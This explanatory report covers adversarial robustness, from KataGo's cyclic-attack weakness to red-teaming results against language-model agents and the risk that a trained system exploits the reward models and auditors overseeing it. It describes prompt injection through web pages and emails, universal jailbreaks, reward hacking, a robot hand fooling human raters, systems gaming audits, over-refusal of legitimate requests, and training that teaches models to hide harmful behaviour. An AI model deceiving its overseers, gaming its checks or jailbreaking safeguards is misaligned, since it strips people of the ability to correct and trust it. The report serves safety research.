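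Poor coverage can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers added cyclic positions to its training. According to Wu, the network now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem is unsolved. People can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of many combinations of ring size, eye shape and surrounding groups, and there are too many to cover.

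Wang and colleagues looked for a sign of this difference inside the network by comparing positions in which a single stone determined whether a ring was complete. A few channels in a later layer responded very differently depending on whether the ring was complete, and adversarial training changed those channels in a similar way. The network therefore contains some information about rings, but these comparisons don't show why it fails to use that information reliably.

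The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem is coverage, training against varied opponents might expose more weaknesses than self-play does. If the network generalizes poorly from examples, even varied opponents may not be enough. Developers would then need either attacks that take less compute, so that they can generate many more examples, or a network that learns the concept from fewer. Tseng and colleagues think training needs to be more diverse and defences need to generalize better.

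### What the theorems can account for

A lack of data in the sense of Schmidt and colleagues can't explain KataGo's failures. Perfect play in Go follows from known rules, unlike the hidden classes in their two-cloud task, so a learner with unlimited computation would need no examples. One could treat the empty board as the only input and every possible opponent strategy as its perturbation set. Robust empirical risk minimization on this single example would then mean finding a player that does as well as possible against every opponent.

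The hard part is computing the opponent's best strategy. Self-play instead trains against a copy of the current player, and the nine-round procedure trains against whatever attack the latest agent finds. The sample-complexity theorems of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri assume that training can find a classifier that resists all allowed perturbations of its training examples, so they don't apply to either procedure.

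Perfect play on a full board is almost certainly out of reach. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and Wu says the largest board rigorously solved is 5×5 or perhaps 5×6. Every practical program must therefore have some weaknesses, but this doesn't explain why KataGo loses to strategies that amateurs can beat. A program that played like KataGo but handled rings as an amateur does would avoid these losses with little extra computation. The cryptographic theorems don't explain these losses well either, because they describe tasks where no efficient learner can resist the attack, whereas KataGo quickly learned to resist almost every attack included in its training.

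Accuracy and robustness conflicted in practice. The nine-round version of KataGo lost 66% of games to its undefended predecessor when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had deliberately accepted some loss of ordinary strength, and their simplifications to KataGo's self-play may have contributed. The result resembles the finite-data conflict that Raghunathan and colleagues described. The rule against premature passing hardly weakened KataGo. The patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits.

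The geometric theorems are harder to apply to Go. They concern small changes to randomly drawn inputs, but a Go adversary influences the whole game from the first move, and moving a single stone can reverse the result.

### Other games and newer versions of KataGo

Researchers have found weaknesses in strong agents for other games by searching for many different failures at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) tested TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football, by dividing the pitch into 160 areas and searching each for situations in which TiZero does much worse than a reference player would, some of which involve the offside rule. The search keeps the worst case from each area, whereas a Go adversary usually settles on the first attack that works. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied a stronger adversary in small poker games, one that can remove some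 of an agent's legal moves.

KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe an experimental feature from October 2025 for people who use the program to analyse games. If KataGo finds a good move that it had missed, it can use that finding when the user returns to an earlier position. This could correct a blind spot after someone has explored it, but the feature is off by default and doesn't retrain the network.

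In 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to a cyclic attack, so a new architecture alone is weak evidence that the vulnerability is gone. A convincing test would train new adversarial agents against these networks.

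In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game, Shin used ordinary Go strategy, avoiding complicated fights and building up secure territory. By contrast, the expert who used the cyclic attack had beaten KataGo after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

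## Robustness of language models in public use

Anyone can attack a public language model and keep adjusting the attack until it works, as the agents trained against KataGo did. Developers and governments prepare for this with red teaming, in which people try to make a model break its rules so that the developer can fix the weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of an unusually large red-teaming competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the competition.

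Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight developers. Each model worked as an agent with simulated tools, such as a database of medical records. In each of 44 scenarios, participants tried to make the model break its rules in a particular way, such as by disclosing another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts settled appeals.

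Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused over 62,000 violations, a success rate of about 3.4%. The average rate per session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% for attacks through the conversation itself and 27.1% for attacks through third-party material that the agent reads, such as web pages or emails. An agent that reads more outside material therefore gives the adversary a larger perturbation set.

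The worst case was much worse than these averages. Participants repeatedly got every model to commit every kind of violation they were asked to cause. The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models committed violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Because the attacks were selected for past success, these rates overstate how often a typical attempt works, but an attacker with a collection of proven attacks has the same advantage.

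### Whether more capable models resist better

Models that scored higher on ordinary benchmarks were only slightly harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the competition's attack success rates with scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. Differences in GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Newer models were also not much more robust than older ones.

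That percentage, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, is imprecise because there were only 19 models. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the data fit anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, so they aren't fully independent observations. The competition is good evidence that capability doesn't guarantee robustness, but it leaves open whether capability has some effect.

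Scaling up a model without scaling up its monitor could make the whole system easier to attack. Many developers use a smaller, cheaper model to monitor the main one, and the UK AI Security Institute points out that a capable model may understand messages that a weaker monitor can't.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

The institute also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that defeats a system's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, they needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost any other kind of misuse.

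The experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Robust error was therefore still above zero for every system, but finding an attack took much more effort than before.

Davies (2025) acknowledges in *State of Jailbreaks* that hours of expert work are a rough measure of robustness. The experts needed only 10 minutes to break the earlier system because they already knew of a public attack that worked, whereas they had to invent one for the later system. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore depends on what other attackers had published. Improvement also varied by developer. Davies's team broke some of the latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took about 5 hours.

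### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish attack success rates for their own models, and some of the newer rates are much lower. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from its system card (the safety document published with a model), and VentureBeat gives figures from the earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6.

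| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Forbidden cyber requests | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Forbidden cyber requests | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
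| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no added safeguards | 78.6% |

The results for Opus 4.6 show how much a model's apparent robustness depends on the setting and on the attacker's persistence. Some situations were also harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would have produced at least one success 99% of the time, but the actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

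Even a low attack success rate can add up over repeated attempts. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time, or less often if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios.

Comparing figures from different documents can be misleading. On coding, Opus 4.8 has a higher attack success rate than the older Opus 4.6, which might mean that the newer model is more vulnerable, or that Anthropic used stronger attacks or counted successes differently. Even within one document, the ranking of models can depend on the test. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on an external benchmark from Gray Swan, but on Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

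A model can also lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind, so that rate means little without the rate of wrong refusals. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would never help an attacker but would be useless, much like the networks of Mądry and colleagues that gave the same answer for every image.

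### Failures without an adversary

Repeating questions also exposes failures when nobody is attacking the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models scored 96–98% on easy questions, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistent. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right on 92.4% of families.

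Kelly and colleagues call this consistent performance a model's floor. They use "ceiling" for its performance when one success in several tries is enough. Across 12 representative models, ceilings ranged from 98.5% to 100% and floors from 18.6% to 92.4%. Models with almost identical scores on a benchmark that requires only occasional success can therefore differ greatly in how much users can depend on them.

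If a model gives 16 answers per family, four to each question, and each answer independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, all 16 will be right only 61% of the time. The leading models got all 16 right much more often, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Clustering makes a model more dependable on most questions but helps an adversary, who can return to the same weak point as often as necessary.

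Questions about images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with these than with text questions. More inference compute therefore improves robustness unevenly, just as extra search helped KataGo much more against some attacks than others.

The exam probably overstates how often leading models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries. This is mild adversarial selection against those five models. It did not target the weaknesses of newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the exam did not adapt to their answers. A model's score is therefore closer to its average on unusually awkward questions than to its worst case.

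### Separating scale from added defences

The drop from 41% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models doesn't show how much, if at all, scale improves robustness, because developers add defences at the same time as they add parameters, data and compute. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to new safety training, and the company had already strengthened the classifiers that detect misuse for GPT-5.6.

Changes in the attackers can instead hide an improvement in robustness. The competition's organizers added OpenAI's o3 late, when participants had more practice, and warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. Davies reports that whenever developers improved their defences, the institute's team also developed more sophisticated attacks. The team might have needed more than 7 hours for the later system if it had used its earlier methods.

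A few comparisons in the competition come closer to isolating scale, because the same people attacked all the models in the same period. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly more robust. OpenAI may have trained the two models differently, so this is evidence against a large benefit from size but does not rule out a smaller one. Google's models suggest a modest benefit. One reusable attack caused violations in 58% of scenarios with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger model of the same generation.

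Conversely, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness, so something other than capability must account for the difference. It might be training, or it might be that participants had no chance to tailor attacks to o4-mini, because it was not in the competition.

Researchers can test the effect of inference compute by varying how much the same model reasons. Turning on extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini's robustness. These gains are much smaller than those Zaremba and colleagues measured on earlier OpenAI reasoning models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* suggests that extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to look for signs of an attack.

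Defences can also make a given model more robust without any change in scale. In one model that Davies's team tested, finding a universal jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its defences, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. On a graphical interface, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions that accompany each conversation on Anthropic's website than without them.

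The 30-fold difference within a single model is almost as large as the 40-fold difference between two systems released six months apart. Added defences could therefore explain nearly all of that improvement, with little or no contribution from scale. But the within-model figure may overstate the effect of defences. Fewer legitimate requests resemble biological misuse, so developers can block it more strictly without refusing as many harmless requests.

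Anthropic's newest models offer a cleaner way to measure the effect of defences. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone. If the same team attacked both with equal effort, any difference in their robustness would come from the safeguards. Measuring the effect of scale instead requires models of different sizes that have the same safety training and safeguards and face the same attackers. Howe and colleagues came close to this in their controlled experiments, but their largest model had 14 billion parameters.

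## What this implies for aligning AI systems with the help of other AI systems

Many methods for aligning a main system, the one that will eventually act in the world, use a helper model to train or check it. If training adjusts the main system until the helper scores it highly, it rewards any way of getting a high score, including exploiting the helper's errors. The main system can therefore attack the helper, as a human adversary might. In 2023, some of the researchers who attacked KataGo argued that many alignment methods would fail for this reason if helpers stayed as fragile as other AI systems.

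### How training can attack a helper

The most familiar helper is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, which takes far fewer human judgements than asking people about every answer.

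The reward model learns from ordinary answers, but training then moves the language model towards whatever scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says this can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking. The main system doesn't have to be clever or malicious to do it. The agent that beat KataGo loses to amateurs, and simple gradient methods fool much more complicated image classifiers.

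The KataGo researchers worry more about fragile helpers than about fragile main systems, because a helper's errors during training can determine what the main system becomes. If the main system is aligned, outsiders may sometimes trick it without causing a disaster.

### Which methods are most exposed

The researchers rated five kinds of method on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. These ratings are their judgement, not measurements.

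| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on how much computation is available for finding an exploit and how much information the main system has about the helper. Its incentive to do so depends mostly on whether the helper's output is the training signal.

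Using a learned reward carries the highest risk because exploiting the reward model directly raises the number that training maximizes. People can correct the reward model during training, but the main system may find exploits faster than people can fix them. It may also learn to fool the people. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

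Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they can't assess alone, for example by having two models debate in front of a human judge. This may prevent the main system from exploiting human limitations. But it doesn't protect against an output that fools both the person and the AI assistant, and the main system still trains on their verdict.

Imitation learning trains the main system to reproduce examples of human behaviour. Because the examples are fixed, the system has little to exploit, and the closest equivalent of reward hacking is overfitting, which is fairly harmless. Training could still produce a system with goals of its own, which might then try to deceive other helpers. Imitation also limits performance to roughly the human level.

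Iterated distillation and amplification tries to get past that limit. An imitation-trained model splits a hard question into parts, copies of the model answer them, and a new model learns to reproduce the combined answer. The model has little incentive to exploit its copies, because it has reason to avoid sub-questions they would get wrong. But it could easily exploit them because it shares their weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread to the rest. KataGo's training is similar, with search as the amplification step, and even ten million visits per move didn't remove the program's blind spot.

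Auditing tools test a system or inspect its weights without supplying a training signal, and a system has little direct control over its own weights. But a system with long-term goals that expects an audit may try to pass it. Developers also select for systems that pass, because they are unlikely to scrap an expensive system after one failed audit. Suppose they retrain and retest after each failure, but every version has the same flaw and the audit misses it 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions passes, even if none tries to deceive anyone.

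### Three futures for robustness

How long these risks last depends on when researchers solve robustness, if they ever do. The KataGo researchers count it as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet this low bar and still lose 10% on every trade to people who know how to trick it. The researchers consider three possibilities for when robustness is solved relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.

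In the first future, robustness comes before transformative AI, so helpers are reliable by the time they have to oversee the most powerful systems. If the solution arrives gradually or only just in time, fragile helpers will still cause trouble, but mostly while people can judge the main system's work themselves, though people could miss subtle or rare exploits. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Given that progress so far, this future looks doubtful if transformative AI is close.

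In the second scenario, robustness comes after transformative AI. Companies would have much more money at stake in robustness by then, and AI could do part of the research. But the precursors of transformative AI would still be vulnerable. Developers can protect a system from outside attackers by disconnecting it from the internet or limiting who may use it, but they can't isolate a helper AI from the main system it has to examine. The researchers find some hope in cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another until modern designs withstood decades of attack.

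In the third case, nobody ever solves robustness, because attacks improve as fast as defences. People, for example, can still be manipulated, sometimes into giving everything they own to a cult. Even a capable and well-intentioned AI system could then be tricked into causing harm. Rival states or AI systems might deter one another by threatening retaliation, but deterrence is unstable when it is hard to tell who attacked.

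In the second and third futures, developers have to align very capable systems with helpers that those systems can exploit.

### Whether larger reward models are harder to fool

Reward models are easier to test than chatbots, because it is clear when an attack on a score has succeeded. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used prompts with one good answer and three worse ones, keeping only those where the good answer scored highest. They then edited the worse answers, testing 256 versions per step for up to 512 steps. An attack succeeded if a worse answer scored higher than the good one.

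The table gives their success rates against three sizes of a public reward model, which its developers trained on 26 million comparisons, apparently without adversarial training. The average number of steps is in brackets. The last column shows a different attack, which inserts an unrelated sentence into the good answer and succeeds if the score rises.

| Parameters | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Unrelated sentence |
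|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86% (198) | 86% (230) | 95% (111) | 0.5% |
| 3 billion | 57% (347) | 68% (308) | 90% (180) | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 84% (215) | 88% (166) | 94% (118) | 2.0% |

The middle model was the hardest to fool by editing, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. Unrelated sentences raised the score more often in larger models. Three models can't establish a trend, and the largest started from a different generation of language model than the other two. But the results contradict the expectation that a larger reward model is always harder to exploit.

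Adversarial training had a clearer effect. A combination of four training methods reduced the success rate of simple edits against another 3-billion-parameter reward model from 93% to 63%, and that of unrelated sentences from 2.3% to 0.03%. The model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. Swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, although they took more steps.

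This partial robustness was useful in RLHF. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model once against an ordinary reward model and once against an adversarially trained one. The second version won about 46% of comparisons between the two and lost 40% to 43%, depending on the training settings. It also stayed closer to the original language model, which suggests less reward hacking. Another language model judged these comparisons, so the result also depends on an AI helper's judgment.

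### How small errors grow under optimization

Before 2026, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a better reward model, a result summarized in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) works out how large the loss can be.

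Developers usually penalize the main model for moving too far from the base model it started as. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for each answer diverge. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\tilde r(y)$ is the reward model's score, the best possible result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

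$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Now suppose $\tilde r(y)$ is the true reward plus an error $N(y)$. The error multiplies the answer's weight by $e^{N(y)/\lambda}$. Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight by 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$, but by 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Suppose, for example, that one in 10,000 of the base model's answers is flawed and worth 0 points, and the rest are good and worth 1 point. The reward model scores the good answers correctly but gives the flawed ones 2 points.

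| Penalty $\lambda$ | Share of flawed answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

This reward model would be 99.99% accurate in a test on ordinary answers. That is accurate enough if the penalty is strong, but if it is weak, the main model produces almost only answers that the reward model misjudges, while the main model's measured score keeps improving.

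Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a general formula for the gap between training on the true reward and on the reward model, in which the reward model's error enters through the same exponential. An equal error on every answer cancels out, so only errors that favour some answers over others do harm. They also proved that the gap is at most the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers, times the spread of the true rewards, times a constant that depends on $\lambda$. In the example, this constant has to exceed 3,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$, so average accuracy guarantees little when the penalty is weak.

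Collecting more of the usual comparisons may not remove the error, because they record which answer people prefer but not by how much. A reward model can therefore predict the choices perfectly and still get the size of the differences badly wrong. The formula describes an ideal optimizer, and practical training may not follow it closely. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms gained much less reward than the theory allows for the same KL divergence.

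### Whether frequent correction is enough

A critic of the KataGo researchers' argument replied that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model as long as people keep giving feedback during training. When the main model finds an exploit, it starts giving answers that use it. People see some of these answers and rate them badly, the developer updates the reward model, and such answers no longer get a high reward. The reward model only has to be right about answers that the current main model is likely to give, and the KL penalty limits how far the main model can move between updates to the reward model.

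If this is correct, a fragile reward model just needs more human comparisons. How many it needs depends on sample efficiency, which the critic expects to keep improving with scale. The critic also argues that hacked reward models would mostly make products visibly worse, giving companies a commercial reason to fix them early. The same reasoning extends to debate and other kinds of scalable oversight, but it requires that the people giving feedback can recognize an exploit.

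Repeated feedback is already common. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that developers have used it for Claude and Llama models, but that its sample efficiency could be much better. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model after every 64 comparisons. They also train 100 small variants of the reward model's final layers and ask for feedback on the pair of answers about which the variants disagree most. On a 9-billion-parameter model, this method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Extrapolating the curves, they expect a million comparisons with their method to match a billion with ordinary RLHF.

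This only partly supports the reply. The models compared were all about the same size, so the improvement came from a better algorithm. A larger AI model simulated the human feedback and judged the final answers, so an answer that fooled this model would have counted as a success. Howe and colleagues' adversarial training experiments are more direct evidence for an effect of scale, because larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples.

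Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the correction process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the main model's latest answers, retrained the reward model and trained the main model again. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the answers in place of people. The trained reward model agreed more closely with this judge after each round, and larger trained reward models gave better results. But improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth in every variant they tried. The models they trained were tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters for the main model and at most 160 million for the reward model, so larger ones might behave differently.

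The most reliable procedure returned the main model to its starting point before each round. When training continued from the previous round's model instead, a model that had learned to exploit the reward model usually failed to recover, even after the reward model improved. This is evidence against the assumption that late correction only requires extra comparisons. The KataGo researchers had raised a more serious worry that if training rewards harmful behaviour for a while, later corrections might teach the main model to hide it better instead of removing it.

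The disagreement is largely about how much a helper, such as a reward model, learns from each correction. Suppose an exploit combines 20 features, each either present or absent. A helper that learns about each feature separately might need about 20 corrections, whereas one that has to see every combination would need about a million. In the second case the helper saves little work, and developers might as well ask people to rate the main model's answers directly. Go is a discouraging precedent, since nine rounds of defence taught KataGo to resist each known attack but left it open to new variations that no amateur would fall for. A language model may generalize better from a correction than KataGo did, because it starts with much broader knowledge.

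The reply is also weaker for systems that surpass people. The KataGo researchers expect current RLHF to need little feedback because it mostly brings out abilities the language model already has. Teaching new, superhuman abilities could take much more reinforcement learning, when human feedback is expensive and less reliable.

### Which theorems apply

Most robustness theorems require a perturbation set, and alignment, like open-ended conversation, has no agreed perturbation set. It often has no agreed correct labels either, because people may disagree about which of two long answers is better or change their minds after further thought. Developers therefore can't use the sample complexity bounds to calculate how many comparisons a robust reward model needs. Tamber and colleagues avoided this problem by editing answers already known to be worse, but those edits cover only a small part of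 what a main model could write.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness applies more easily to reward models, by analogy. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier relies on features that an adversary can reverse. Answer length may play a similar role. Suppose longer answers are better on average because they contain more information. A reward model that takes length into account then predicts human choices more accurately, but the main model can add length without adding information. Wolf and colleagues list a bias towards length among the commonly reported forms of over-optimization. More comparisons of ordinary answers would only confirm that length is a useful clue, but comparisons that include padded answers could correct the bias.

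Proofs that some bad input exists don't establish how much computation it takes to find one. Almost any imperfect helper fails on some inputs, and the geometric theorems show that, for some distributions, such inputs lie close to most others. But if finding an exploit would take more optimization than the training run performs, the helper may be good enough. A failed search for exploits is still weak evidence of safety, because, as *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* points out, people have broken language models with kinds of prompts that no automated search had found.

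In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter with substantially less computing power than the model can catch every harmful prompt. They accept that the model in their proof may behave in contrived ways. Like other constructions based on cryptography, the proof rules out a general guarantee that such filters work, but it doesn't show that filters for existing models must fail.

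The formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues applies most directly, because it describes RLHF itself and needs no perturbation set. It relates the damage to the reward model's errors and the strength of the penalty, both of which developers can influence.

### Working with fragile helpers

If helpers stay fragile, developers can still limit how hard they optimize against them. They can use a stronger KL penalty, or they can sample several answers from an imitation-trained model and use the one the reward model scores highest. In the invented example, where one answer in 10,000 is flawed but overrated, sampling this way picks a flawed answer 0.16% of the time with 16 samples and 63% with 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that this sampling method gains nearly as much reward as is theoretically possible for a given KL divergence, but each answer takes many times the usual inference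 compute.

Developers can also avoid building on a model that has already exploited its helper. The KataGo researchers suggest returning the main model to an earlier checkpoint after each correction and repeating the training with the improved helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same exploit, rather than resist every exploit the first time. If the main model turns out very differently the second time, that is a sign that the earlier helper was exploited. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues support such resets, although repeating the training takes more compute and feedback.

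All these measures reduce performance somewhat. A main model that stays close to imitation is safer from reward hacking but less able to exceed human ability, so competing companies will want to optimize further.

Independent checks could catch some of the flawed systems that a single check misses. If three checks each miss 10% of flawed systems and their errors are independent, only one flawed system in 1,000 passes all three. If all three miss the same systems, one in ten does. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* considers shared weaknesses likely, because few text collections are large enough to train language models and many models therefore learn from similar data.

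Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging $n$ reward models shrinks the gap at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, again only if the models' errors cancel out on average. At that rate, halving the gap takes four times as many models. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but it helped more with larger models.

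Checks that work in different ways are less likely to all fail on the same system, so developers could combine human review, adversarial testing and tools that inspect the main model's weights. The KataGo researchers recommend that the main model have no access to such tools and that developers keep the results out of its training. Keeping the results out is difficult, because a developer who learns that a model has failed a check will usually want to change its training.
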